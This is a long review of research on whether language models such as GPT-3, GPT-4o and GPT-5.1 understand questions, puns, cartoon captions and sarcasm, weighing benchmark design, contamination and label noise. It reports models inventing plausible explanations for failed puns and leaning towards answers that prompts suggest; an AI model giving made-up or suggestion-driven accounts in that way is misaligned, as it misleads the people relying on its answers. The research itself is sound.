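Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and Massimo Chiriatti argued in 2020 that some questions can reveal whether the one answering understands anything. They gave GPT-3 a mathematical, a semantic and an ethical test, and concluded that it was not designed to pass any of them. The philosopher C. J. Blunt objected to all three tests in *Imitating Imitation*.

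In the mathematical test, GPT-3 correctly solved x + 4 = 10 but answered 50,000 to x + 40,000 = 100,000. Blunt replied that OpenAI had already reported this weakness with large numbers. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions right, but only about 25% of four-digit sums and 10% of five-digit ones. OpenAI had found only two of the 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems, with their answers, in the training text, so GPT-3 can't have copied most of its answers. Blunt suggests it had learned some way of calculating.

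That is a good argument against pure recall. But a person who can subtract three-digit numbers can usually subtract longer ones by repeating the same steps, and GPT-3 mostly couldn't. Floridi and Chiriatti's second equation is also easier than most five-digit sums, because setting the zeros aside leaves 10 − 4. GPT-3 had just solved that problem but still got the second equation wrong.

The semantic test asked how many feet fit in a shoe, and GPT-3 wrote a conversation in which a man tells a boy "Ten". Blunt noticed that the prompt began with a lower-case letter and ended with a stray quotation mark. Text like that usually comes from the middle of a story, so GPT-3 continued the story. Blunt had no access to GPT-3 but tried the prompt on GPT-2, which also produced dialogue. Floridi and Chiriatti didn't report their settings or how many answers they generated. The ethical test had the same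 stray quotation mark, and GPT-3 responded with a report about a man who holds racist views. That response shows that GPT-3 could produce such text, but doesn't bear on whether it could reason.

Blunt then got GPT-2 to give the right answer about the shoe, "One", by starting with two silly questions whose answer was also "One". A system can therefore give the answer that was supposed to reveal understanding without understanding the question. This is a problem for Floridi and Chiriatti, and equally for anyone who takes a correct answer from GPT-3 as proof that it understood.

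### Newer models, old questions

By 2022, GPT-3 no longer seemed to make some of the published errors. That January, Gary Smith, another critic, asked it whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes and got four contradictory answers. When he asked twice more in March, it advised against it both times. Smith also tried two of Marcus and Davis's prompts and got better answers than they had. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), he suspected that OpenAI's contractors were correcting the answers by hand.

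OpenAI denied this, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. The company had hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for its instruction-tuned models, but they weren't writing replies to users. One reader repeatedly asked another of Smith's questions, about whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and got both good and bad answers, so some of the apparent overnight corrections may just have been different samples from the same model.

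That June, the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*: Marcus finds errors that supposedly show a lack of true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher fixes them, and Marcus finds new ones. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and counted between five and seven successes. He then ran the six failures from the magazine article and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He gave half a point for the prompt about a lawyer with a stained suit who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, because GPT-3 wrote that this was inappropriate but might be excusable. GPT-3 completed Penny's explanation of why Janet shouldn't buy Jack a top with "He will like a bottom", which Alexander found hilarious but gave no credit.

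Alexander argued that none of Marcus's examples identified something that models like GPT-3 could never do. He didn't claim to have shown that Marcus was wrong about intelligence. He compared the improvements to fixing the repeated greetings of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which wouldn't make it intelligent. But he couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training, because OpenAI's version at the time, text-davinci-002, was instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat a story about mixed drinks as a request for a sensible answer.

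Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that OpenAI had fixed particular examples but not the general problem, which was that its models had no working model of the world. He added that the examples might have entered the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. Davis had also found a new failure. When GPT-3 was asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and told to think step by step, it allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day.

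Alexander turned down the bet because he agreed that they would. He still thought the errors were weak evidence, and he asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right, and the newer model got 63%. One child is a very small sample, but the result illustrates that people can get these questions wrong and still be able to reason.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, had run 80 of their prompts through text-davinci-002 by the time Alexander answered. They graded 40 answers (50%) as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. The success rate in 2020 was 45%, and they called the change a slight improvement. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers but got some things wrong that the original had got right. In one story, a hiker who reaches Gloucester has to turn back because the bridge is in a town further south. The 2020 model recognised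 at both settings that the hiker had gone too far, but the 2022 model advised continuing north.

Davis and Marcus also pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. Suppose a model gets each of six questions right half the time. If someone picks an occasion when it got all six wrong and asks again, it will get three right on average, and four or more about 34% of the time, without having improved.

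The 2020 results show that this wasn't just a theoretical worry:

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0 | GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0.7 | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Failure | Failure | Right | Flawed |
| Table wider than the doorway | Failure | Success | Right | Success |
| Lawyer's bathing suit | Failure | Failure | Half credit | Failure |
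| A top for Jack | Failure | Failure | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | Failure | Not run | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Success | Failure | Right | Success |

The original GPT-3 had already answered two of Alexander's four successful prompts correctly in 2020, at whichever setting the magazine article didn't print. These were the table and lemonade prompts, the two that Smith had rerun.

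Davis and Marcus's own comparison is also flawed, because their 45% for 2020 combines results at two temperatures, zero and 0.7, while in 2022 they used only 0.7. The 2022 score of 50% is a large improvement on the 31% at 0.7 in 2020, although it's lower than the 59% at zero. The other settings and the set of prompts also differed slightly. Temperature may also explain the lost ability that they highlight, adding up frogs on a log. GPT-3 got the sum right in 2020 at a temperature of zero, but they didn't test it at 0.7 that year.

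In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts, and it answered every one correctly. Only six of these had been GPT-3's failures, and the other nine came from tests of GPT-2. The reader also told GPT-4 to keep its answers short, which the earlier tests hadn't done. GPT-4 could have learned some of the answers from its training text, because Marcus and Davis had already explained the right solutions to several of the questions in the magazine, and Alexander had published good answers with tick marks beside them. The reader reworded a couple of the questions and GPT-4 still got them right, which makes memorisation less likely, but that is too few to rule it out.

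If GPT-4 worked out the answers, then a language model can do what the questions require, which would count against the strongest version of Marcus's argument. The mathematical results of 2026 would also count against it. But GPT-4 was a different model with different training, so its answers can't show whether GPT-3 knew that grape juice was harmless.

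## Testing whether a model understands jokes

GPT-3 handled puns worse than most other kinds of humour. A Tom Swifty is a pun in which the adverb after "Tom said" also plays on what Tom said, as in "I got a great deal on my new Raybans", Tom said shadily. Lit Hub, a literary website, reported that GPT-3 had written several of these. But Gwern Branwen, whose experiments Lit Hub was describing, wrote in July 2020 that GPT-3 "just doesn't get puns".

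Whether that is right depends on what understanding a pun involves. A pun has only a few parts, and researchers can check whether a model has identified each one, so puns are easier to test than most jokes.

### What a pun requires

*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) follows earlier researchers in dividing a pun into a pun word, an alternative word, and a sense for each. The rest of the sentence has to support both senses. In one example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", the pun word is "dragon" and the alternative is "drag on". The first sense fits because fairy tales often have dragons. The second fits because long stories can drag on, and because "tendency to" needs a verb after it. If the sentence were about long meetings, the joke would fail, because "drag on" would still fit but nothing would support "dragon".

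Some puns depend on a word that doesn't appear in the sentence, so the reader has to find it by its sound. Other puns use one word in two senses, as when a maths book is sad because it has too many problems. To understand those, the reader needs to know both meanings but not the word's pronunciation.

Researchers have asked models to produce, recognise, explain and judge jokes. When a model produces a good joke, it may be repeating one, or the person prompting it may have supplied most of the joke, as happened with the bottomless pit. A joke on a subject the tester picked is better evidence, although a model can sometimes write one by fitting new words into a familiar template.

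In tests of joke recognition, a model usually answers yes or no, so it can often be right by guessing. It may also be noticing only that a text is laid out like a joke. For these reasons, *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on memes and cartoons, calls scores for correct labels weak proxies for understanding.

Explaining a pun is harder to do by luck, especially if the model has to name both words and both senses. But the model may have seen explanations of well-known jokes in its training data, and a fluent paraphrase of a joke can look like an explanation. Asking which of two jokes is funnier is the least useful test of understanding, because people who understand both may still disagree.

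### GPT-3's explanations of puns

Branwen's verdict was a reply to abramdemski (2020), who asked in *How "honest" is GPT-3?* about a conversation Branwen had published. In it, GPT-3 offered "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" as a cat pun and explained that "cats" could replace "fish". When Branwen objected that the two words sound nothing alike, GPT-3 answered that a computer had mistaken one question for the other. abramdemski wondered whether such explanations had anything to do with how GPT-3 came up with its puns, or whether it had learned to imitate people telling puns and people explaining them as two separate things.

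Branwen gave GPT-3 three puns with good explanations, then asked it to explain a fourth, in which the television channel Adult Swim calls its shops "Brick and Morty". The name combines "brick and mortar" with *Rick and Morty*, a cartoon the channel shows. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 "fails abysmally", which is too harsh for this pun. Three of GPT-3's four answers mention brick-and-mortar shops, although each adds something confused.

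GPT-3 then continued the pattern by writing out more jokes and explaining them. In one, a flight attendant tells a vulture with two dead raccoons that passengers are allowed only one carrion bag. GPT-3 wrote that carrion means dead animals but didn't mention carry-on bags. In another, one melon says "Cantaloupe" to the other. GPT-3 wrote that the puns were on "cantaloupe" and "cantaloupes" but left out "can't elope". So GPT-3 could write out a pun and, with the same prompt, fail to explain it, which fits the idea that it had learned the two things separately. Branwen thought it had memorised some of the jokes.

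Another user suggested that GPT-3 might be imitating older, weaker chatbots when it wrote nonsense. Branwen doubted this because he had noticed no difference in output quality between prompts that mentioned an AI and prompts that didn't.

Branwen's explanation was tokenization, which hides how words sound. "Sail" and "sale" can be as different to GPT-3 as any other two words. It can learn that they sound alike only indirectly, from texts in which people rhyme them, confuse them or pun on them, and it must do so for a huge number of pairs. This would also explain why GPT-3 was much better at satire and parody, which depend less on sound.

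If Branwen was right, models should have more trouble with puns on sound, like "dragon", than with puns on two senses of one word. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in later models in *A good pun is its own reword*. For 100 puns of each kind, three people checked what each explanation of the pun mentioned. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, gave the second meaning for 81% of the puns on one word but only 57% of the puns on sound. For GPT-4-Turbo, the figures were 93% and 85%. Explanations written by people showed almost no gap, at 95% and 93%.

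Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, looked at the mistakes a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made when it had to supply the alternative word. Many of its wrong answers sounded little like the pun word. They then gave small models a list of similar-sounding words from a pronunciation dictionary, and the scores went up. This suggests that missing information about sound was part of the problem. But as the researchers describe it, a model got the list only for puns it had already got wrong, so the list could only raise its score.

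GPT-3's failures with puns are weak evidence about its reasoning. If a model doesn't know that "carrion" sounds like "carry-on", it can't work out a pun on the two, however well it reasons about other things.

### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten wordings and starting a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). Some replies contained more than one joke, so they collected 1,008. Twenty-five jokes accounted for 909 of these, and four jokes made up half the total. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. All 25 are easy to find online.

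About half of the other 99 were altered versions of the common ones, and some alterations spoiled the joke. One of the 25 is about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. In another joke, a man puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. ChatGPT also produced a version in which a man puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which has the form of a joke but no longer makes sense.

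This is good evidence that ChatGPT was usually repeating jokes, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't make up new ones, since people who are asked for a joke mostly tell one they have heard. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for jokes about machine learning, ChatGPT wrote that a neural network went to therapy because it was suffering from overfitting. They thought this fell just short of a valid joke, though it does use "suffering" in two senses. They also suspected that ChatGPT had learned its most frequent jokes during the extra training given to its base model. If so, the original GPT-3 may have repeated itself less.

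Jentzsch and Kersting next asked ChatGPT to explain the 25 jokes, and 23 of the explanations were sound. One of the two failures was on a joke about a chicken that crosses the playground to get to the other slide. ChatGPT said the joke played on a playground slide and a slide in baseball, and missed the older joke about the chicken crossing the road. Since the 25 jokes are among the most familiar in English, the sound explanations don't show that ChatGPT worked them out.

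ChatGPT's response to a failed joke is more informative. It had once produced a joke in which a cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". When asked why this was funny, it said that the phrase was a pun on "to get categorized". The explanation is made up, but Jentzsch and Kersting encouraged one by always asking ChatGPT to explain why "this joke is funny", which implies that the joke works.

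They avoided this problem in a third experiment, which asked only "What kind of sentence is that". They rewrote the 25 jokes by hand to remove the wordplay, the silly topic or the question-and-answer format, alone or in combination:

| Version | Wordplay | Silly topic | Question and answer | Labelled as jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 originals | Yes | Usually | Yes | All |
| 19 rewritten | No | Yes | Yes | Somewhat under half |
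| 25 rewritten | No | No | Yes | None |
| 25 rewritten | Yes | Usually | No | Somewhat under half |
| 25 rewritten | No | Usually | No | None |

Removing the wordplay from the original jokes cut the share that ChatGPT labelled as jokes by more than half, and removing it from the one-sentence versions cut the share to zero. But ChatGPT also labelled many sentences as jokes when they had only a joke's topic and format. It failed to label many real puns as jokes once they were single sentences, though this may be partly because of the question's wording, since a grammatical description is a reasonable answer to "What kind of sentence is that".

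### Shortcuts in the old pun tests

Most research on recognising puns has used a collection made for a 2017 competition. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspected that models could do well on it through shortcuts, so they compared it with two other sets. One, from an earlier project, pairs each of 632 puns with a version in which a single changed word removes the pun. They made the other from 128 puns, some of them original, and rewrote each one as an ordinary sentence.

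They first trained RoBERTa-large, a language model far smaller than GPT-3, to pick out the puns in the 2017 collection. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P, the share of texts labelled as puns that really are puns, with recall R, the share of the puns that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

RoBERTa had an F1 score of 92.5 on unused examples from the 2017 collection, but only 65.7 and 64.0 on the other two sets. Half of the texts in each of those two sets are puns, so a program that labels everything a pun would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 score would be 66.7, slightly higher than RoBERTa's on either set.

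The model had probably learned templates. Many puns in the 2017 collection follow a pattern such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", and Tom Swifties are also common. Zangari and Marcuzzo found six such patterns. In the test portion of the collection, 171 of the 173 texts that used one were puns, so a model could classify nearly all of them correctly without understanding the jokes.

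Larger models did better but had some of the same weakness. Zangari and Marcuzzo tested seven, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4o's best scores were 93 on the old collection and 83 and 87 on the other two sets. For each of the six patterns, the researchers also made 100 puns and 100 ordinary sentences, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic". GPT-4o's precision fell from 98% on the old collection to 80% on these, and R1's fell from 85% to 70%. The pattern about things that never die consistently misled the models, but sentences about Tom didn't.

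### Puns with one word changed

The hardest test in *Pun Unintended* uses familiar puns altered so that the remembered answer is wrong. Zangari and Marcuzzo took 200 puns and replaced the pun word in four ways. Each replacement was meant to ruin the pun, so the right answer is that the sentence is not a pun. They gave every model several prompts, the simplest of which asked only for yes or no. GPT-4o did best with a prompt that included a definition and examples and required it to name the two words behind any pun it found.

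| Ending of "Long fairy tales have a tendency to..." | Type of replacement | GPT-4o correct, yes or no only | GPT-4o correct, naming the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| dragon | None (the original pun) | 99% | 93% |
| wyvern | Synonym of the pun word | 11% | 37% |
| prolong | Synonym of the alternative | 23% | 59% |
| brag gone | Nonsense that sounds similar | 9% | 33% |
| tick | Random word | 24% | 58% |

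The percentages are for all 200 puns, and the fairy tale sentence is an example. GPT-4o was the best of the seven models overall. With its best prompt, R1 recognised almost every real pun but only 11% of those with a similar-sounding replacement.

With the better prompt, GPT-4o classified 93% of the real puns as puns, compared with 67% of the sentences with a similar-sounding replacement and 41% of those with a synonym of the alternative. It also rejected 99 of 100 unrelated sentences. The changes affected its answers in many cases, but it often still classified a sentence as a pun if it resembled a known one.

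Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that models may have been restoring the original words of the puns without saying so. A model that had memorized the fairy tale joke could treat "wyvern" as "dragon" and answer yes because the original joke is a pun. The results are consistent with this, since the models generally did worst when the new word sounded like the old one or meant the same thing. At least one of the explanations also appears to show it. Given "German sausage jokes are just the sausage", GPT-4o gave "the wurst" as the alternative, which seems to be the word the researchers had removed.

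Other explanations look more like inventions. One model said that "wyvern" was a pun on "wizen", meaning to dry up, although the words sound different and nothing in the sentence suggests drying. Zangari and Marcuzzo hired five native English speakers to examine 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66, the sentence didn't support a meaning that GPT-4o had given, and in 50 the two words weren't similar enough for a pun. Repair alone probably wouldn't produce so many unsupported meanings, because the sentences still contained the context for the original joke. Repair and invention probably both happened, but we can't tell from the experiment how often each did.

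The difference matters because repairing a pun takes some understanding of it, or at least a memory of the original. People repair puns too. Someone who reads that fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern may well recognize the original joke, and might call the sentence a bad pun instead of no pun at all. Showing models a few ruined puns with the right answer before the test could reduce this ambiguity. Zangari and Marcuzzo mention this but didn't try it.

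They also compared the models with an answer key rather than with people labelling the same sentences. The five English speakers judged the models' explanations, and in a pilot they disagreed about which sentences might be accidental puns. People would probably reject most of the ruined puns, but without their scores it's hard to say how far behind them GPT-4o was. The closest comparison is in *Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on spoken puns. In a small comparison, people tended to answer that a recording wasn't a pun, the opposite of GPT-4o's bias. Many of the audio models missed puns too, so not all models are biased towards saying yes.

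GPT-4o's bias may also come from instruction tuning, which can make a model too likely to give the answer a question suggests. In 2024 tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly rejected only 22% of the texts that weren't puns on one word when the prompt leaned towards "pun", but 73% when it leaned the other way. The original GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so researchers would have to test it separately for the same bias.

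### Cartoon captions

Puns are a narrow kind of humour, and many other jokes rely on knowledge of how people behave. *The New Yorker* runs a weekly contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. Hessel and colleagues turned more than a decade of entries into three tests in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022). A model has to pick the caption that belongs to a cartoon, rank a finalist above an entry that didn't make the final, and explain why a good caption is funny.

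The first test can show that a model connects a caption with its picture, but the model might do so because the two involve related things. The second depends partly on taste. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) object in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* that such tests mix understanding a joke with predicting what a particular audience likes. Their test, HumorBench, uses only explanations. A model reads a cartoon's caption and a description of the picture, then explains the joke in its own words.

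One test uses about 300 cartoons, each with a list of one to three facts that a correct explanation must include. In one cartoon, a politician at a podium in a forest speaks to the animals, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that a weasel is also an actual animal. OpenAI's o3 included 87.5% of the required facts, and several other leading models of early 2025 included about 80%. On a harder subset, no model included more than 60%. Some of those jokes need several steps of reasoning, but others need obscure cultural knowledge, so a low score could reflect weak reasoning or missing knowledge.

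GPT-4o graded the explanations. It wrongly gave credit for 15% of the facts that people had judged missing and wrongly refused credit for 7% of those they had judged present. Because most explanations included the required facts, wrong refusals were probably more common overall. The reported figures imply about 16 of them in a check of 300 judgments, compared with about 8 cases of wrongly given credit. GPT-4o's mistakes are therefore more likely to have lowered the top models' scores than raised them, although Narad and colleagues conclude that the grading was lenient and that the scores are upper bounds.

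Contamination is a bigger concern, because some models may have been trained on explanations of the jokes they had to explain. Narad and colleagues took contest captions from public collections, including one that Hessel and colleagues had released with written explanations of jokes.

Still, one result is hard to explain by memorisation. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training an existing model, V3, to reason about mathematics and science problems. R1-Zero did better than V3 on HumorBench, even though the extra training involved no humour. Narad and colleagues take this as evidence that explaining jokes uses general reasoning skills. It is better evidence than the correlation they found between scores on HumorBench and on other reasoning tests, since stronger models tend to do better on everything. But the text that GPT-4o graded included R1-Zero's reasoning, and a longer text is more likely to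 mention a required fact. Narad and colleagues limited this effect by keeping only the last 1,000 tokens, but that is still much longer than the 200 words they had asked for.

### Results from 2026

In April 2026, newer models still tended to report puns where there were none. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Did There*, tested models on captioned pictures, such as two pears holding hands above the words "We make a great pear". They changed each pun in two ways to make similar-looking pictures and captions without a pun. One kind of change might replace the pears with apples.

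GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 93–99% of the real puns. But when asked simply whether there was a pun, they rejected only 10–38% of the pictures without one. GPT-5.1 did best, and its score rose by about 20 points when it was asked instead whether the picture was not a pun.

Asking for an explanation helped much more. When GPT-5.1 had to give the two words and their meanings, it rejected about 90% of the false puns, although it also missed more than a fifth of the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro rejected about two-thirds of the false puns and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 30%. A yes-or-no test would therefore have badly underestimated GPT-5.1's ability, the same problem Branwen complained about with GPT-3's prompts. Companies have released stronger models since these came out in late 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. The task also differs from the written tests GPT-4o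 took because it uses pictures.

Newer models can also write jokes to order. A 2026 competition asked for jokes based on a given headline or pair of words, which makes it hard to reuse an old joke. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, prints examples from three models. Given a headline about the European Union's failure to regulate AI, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the robot uprising was on hold because the killbots had to accept all cookies before firing. The joke connects cookie notices, the EU and the headline in a way that makes sense, and a person would have to think to come up with it, although jokes about cookie notices are common.

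GPT-5 had to write a joke using the words "hammer" and "laptop". In its joke, someone told to do a clean install lays out soap and a towel, which is a good pun on "clean". But the hammer is irrelevant to the pun, and the last line explains that a clean install "means software, not washing".

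## Testing whether a model understands sarcasm

A sarcastic remark can consist of ordinary words. Unlike with a pun, the listener has to work out the second meaning from the situation and from what the speaker probably thinks of it. Sarcasm is a fairer test for GPT-3 than puns because it depends much less on how words sound. But it is also harder to grade, since only the speaker knows for certain whether a remark was sarcastic.

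### What sarcasm requires

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) uses a story about two children fighting in the back of a car. Their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." He means that he doesn't want to listen to them. If the family then stops at a quiet beach and he says the same sentence, he probably means it. A model that uses only the sentence can't interpret both cases correctly.

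The listener has to notice that the literal meaning clashes with the situation, and then infer the speaker's attitude. The clash alone isn't enough. Someone who says "I love the gift" about an ugly jumper is also saying the opposite of what they think, but they want the listener to believe it. A sarcastic speaker wants the listener to see through the remark, and usually wants to mock something. (Researchers often use "irony" and "sarcasm" for the same thing, although irony doesn't need a target.)

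Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, measure the clash with a formula. They rate how positive the literal words are, M, and how positively people would normally feel about the situation, E, both from −1 to 1. A remark counts as possible sarcasm if M and E have opposite signs, and the difference M − E measures how strong the clash is. In the car, M might be 0.8 and E −0.7, which gives a difference of 1.5. On the beach, E might be 0.7, so there is hardly any clash. They add a separate score for how likely the speaker is to have intended sarcasm, because the formula would also pick out the white lie about the jumper.

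### Sarcasm as an excuse for wrong answers

Writing in a sarcastic tone is a different skill from interpreting sarcasm, and models can learn it directly from web text. Forums are full of replies like "Because... gravity... duh", which GPT-3 produced while playing Stephen Hawking in Alex Turner's interviews. A model can learn which words go with that tone without keeping track of what anyone believes. Web text offers less direct evidence of how to interpret sarcasm, because writers rarely explain their ironic remarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model could still pick up some cues, such as a description of the speaker's mood or a cheerful remark in a gloomy passage.

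GPT-3's sarcastic tone also gave its admirers a way to explain its mistakes. One AI Dungeon user argued in 2020 that some of GPT-3's stupid answers were attempts at humour, because its training text was so flippant. This is possible, because on a forum the likely reply to a silly question is a silly answer. But a model that can't answer the question correctly can produce the same words. Like the claim that GPT-3 was only acting like a dumb human, this explanation could be used to excuse any mistake.

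To check whether a model's mistakes are flippant, a tester can ask the same question in a prompt where a joke would be out of place, such as an exam answer key. If the mistakes were flippant, most should disappear. The tester can also offer fixed answers, including a silly mistake and a serious one, and compare the probabilities the model gives them. A model imitating a joker should favour the silly one.

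### SNARKS

One test of sarcasm used on the original GPT-3 was SNARKS, part of BIG-bench, a collection of 204 language tasks contributed by many researchers. In SNARKS, the model must pick the sarcastic sentence from a nearly identical pair. A pair might be "The bus came on time again, what a great service" and "The bus came an hour late again, what a great service". The model can't find the sarcastic sentence from topic, length or tone, because both sentences share them. A tendency to label everything sarcastic doesn't help either, because exactly one sentence in each pair is sarcastic.

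The pairs don't rule out every shortcut. A model may have learned that "great" soon after "late" is usually sarcastic, and could then choose correctly without inferring anything about the speaker.

*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) reports that the BIG-bench team tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on SNARKS, with zero, one, two or five worked examples in the prompt. Human raters took the same tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that other researchers later included SNARKS in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. So no version of GPT-3 in those results had beaten the average rater on SNARKS.

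GPT-3 could still have some ability to detect sarcasm. The BIG-Bench Hard version has 178 questions, and someone guessing would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of attempts. A score of 65%, for example, could be below the human average but very unlikely to come from guessing.

By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones. The researchers revised each new task until two Google models both scored below 70%. The new sarcasm task uses Reddit posts whose writers marked their own sarcasm with "/s". A low score on it could mean that the task demands better inference, or that it includes posts nobody could classify from the text alone.

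### Irony in short stories

Hu and colleagues tested irony alongside six other skills, including recognising white lies, hints and metaphors. Each test had 20 to 40 questions, and 374 people provided the human baseline. For the father in the car, the possible answers were:

- He does not want to listen to his kids' arguments.
- He enjoys listening to his kids fighting.
- The air conditioning gives them some needed cool.
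- He remembers about his wife's birthday.

The researchers put the answers in five different orders and counted a model as correct when it gave the highest probability to the number of the right answer. This format kept the model from responding with a story or a joke, and the type of wrong answer it chose was informative.

The best OpenAI model tested was the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. It scored above chance on all seven skills and came close to human performance on some. But across all the models, the three weakest skills were irony, humour and recognising why someone changes the subject. In the humour test, text-davinci-002 chose people's preferred punchline 55% of the time.

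When text-davinci-002 was wrong, it usually chose the literal meaning, as people did when they were wrong. This counts against the excuse that wrong answers were flippant, at least for this model. If it had been giving silly answers on purpose, it probably wouldn't have favored "He enjoys listening to his kids fighting" over the answer about his wife's birthday.

Hu and colleagues then removed the stories, leaving only the remark and the question. For both people and models, irony scores fell more than scores for any other skill they tested this way. This is the expected result if recognizing irony depends on the story.

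Another experiment makes the result less impressive. When the researchers shuffled the sentences or even the individual words of the stories, the models still did reasonably well on every skill except metaphor. They may have been relying on individual words. Most parents dislike listening to their children fight, so a model could choose the right answer about the father after seeing the word "fighting", whatever he said. The irony test had no matching stories with a sincere speaker, which would have caught a model doing this. The researchers expected people to struggle with the shuffled stories but didn't test this.

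In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used 12 short stories, each with an ironic and a sincere version, and asked whether the speaker believed what they had said. Each person or model saw one version of each story and answered in their own words. Fifty people took the test, and each model took it 15 times in separate chats.

GPT-4 did slightly better than people. GPT-3.5 did clearly worse than people because it took some of the ironic remarks literally, though it made no mistakes on the sincere ones. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, made mistakes on both kinds, so a preference for literal readings doesn't fully explain its errors.

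GPT-4's result is good evidence that it used the situation in each story, because always answering "sincere" or always answering "ironic" would have earned about half the marks. It is also less likely to have memorised the answers, since these stories weren't in the open databases that held the study's other tests. But 12 stories are a small sample, and the models answered all 12 in one chat. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the early stories than on the later ones, so it may have been picking up the format of the test.

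### Who decides what is sarcastic?

In Hu and colleagues' stories, the people who wrote the remark also decided what it meant. Tests built from real posts need labels from somewhere else. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *SarcasmBench*, compared 11 large language models on six collections of posts that used different methods:

- One collection relied on Twitter users who had tagged their own posts with #sarcasm or #irony.
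- Two started from such tags and then had people check the posts.
- One asked authors to supply their own sarcastic posts and to rewrite each of them sincerely.
- Two came from online debates.

Tags come from the one person who knows whether a post was meant sarcastically. But people forget to tag sarcastic posts, and they use tags for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues removed 7,804 noisy posts from the tagged collection, about 15% of the total. People are also most likely to add "#sarcasm" when the words alone might mislead readers, and the test then removes the tag. A model that misses the sarcasm may be making the same mistake that the author expected readers to make.

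Using other people as judges is also a problem, because they may disagree about what is sarcastic. In *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context*, Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2018) paid experienced crowd workers to find the sarcastic sentence in forum posts already known to be sarcastic. The workers reached only modest agreement, even with definitions and examples.

Wrong labels put a ceiling on everyone's score. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and a model is truly right with probability a, its measured accuracy will be

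a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

provided its mistakes have nothing to do with the wrong labels. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will score 85%, and a model that is right 90% of the time will score 78%.

Several of the examples in *SarcasmBench* have doubtful labels. All three models shown classified "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as sarcastic, but it is labelled sincere. Zhang and colleagues say the models erred by relying on the phrase "I just love", but many people would surely read the sentence as a sarcastic complaint about not seeing him. GPT-4 was marked wrong for classifying "Being half spanish and not being able to speak spanish is honestly so disappointing" as sincere, which is how it reads. Another example, labelled sarcastic, is "i love doing laundry", which nobody can classify without knowing the speaker.

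### SarcasmBench's results

GPT-4 was the best large language model in *SarcasmBench*, with an average F1 of 68.4 when the prompt included two labelled examples. RoBERTa, the much smaller model from the pun tests, averaged about 72.5 after training on each collection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that large language models still have a lot to learn about sarcasm.

This comparison is weak evidence for that, because training on a collection teaches a model how that collection's labels work, including their quirks, as it did when RoBERTa learned to spot puns. The figures also may not come from the same test. On the collection of posts labelled by their authors, RoBERTa's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if about 29% of the texts were sarcastic, while the figures for the large language models imply about 13%.

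The scores do show a strong bias in some models. Without examples, Llama 3 8B found every sarcastic post in that collection, but only because it labelled almost everything sarcastic. GPT-4 with two examples did much better. Its scores imply that it found 34 of the 38 sarcastic posts and wrongly flagged 58 of the 261 others. (The paper's written error analysis describes GPT-4 as leaning the other way, but the scores agree with one another and are probably right.)

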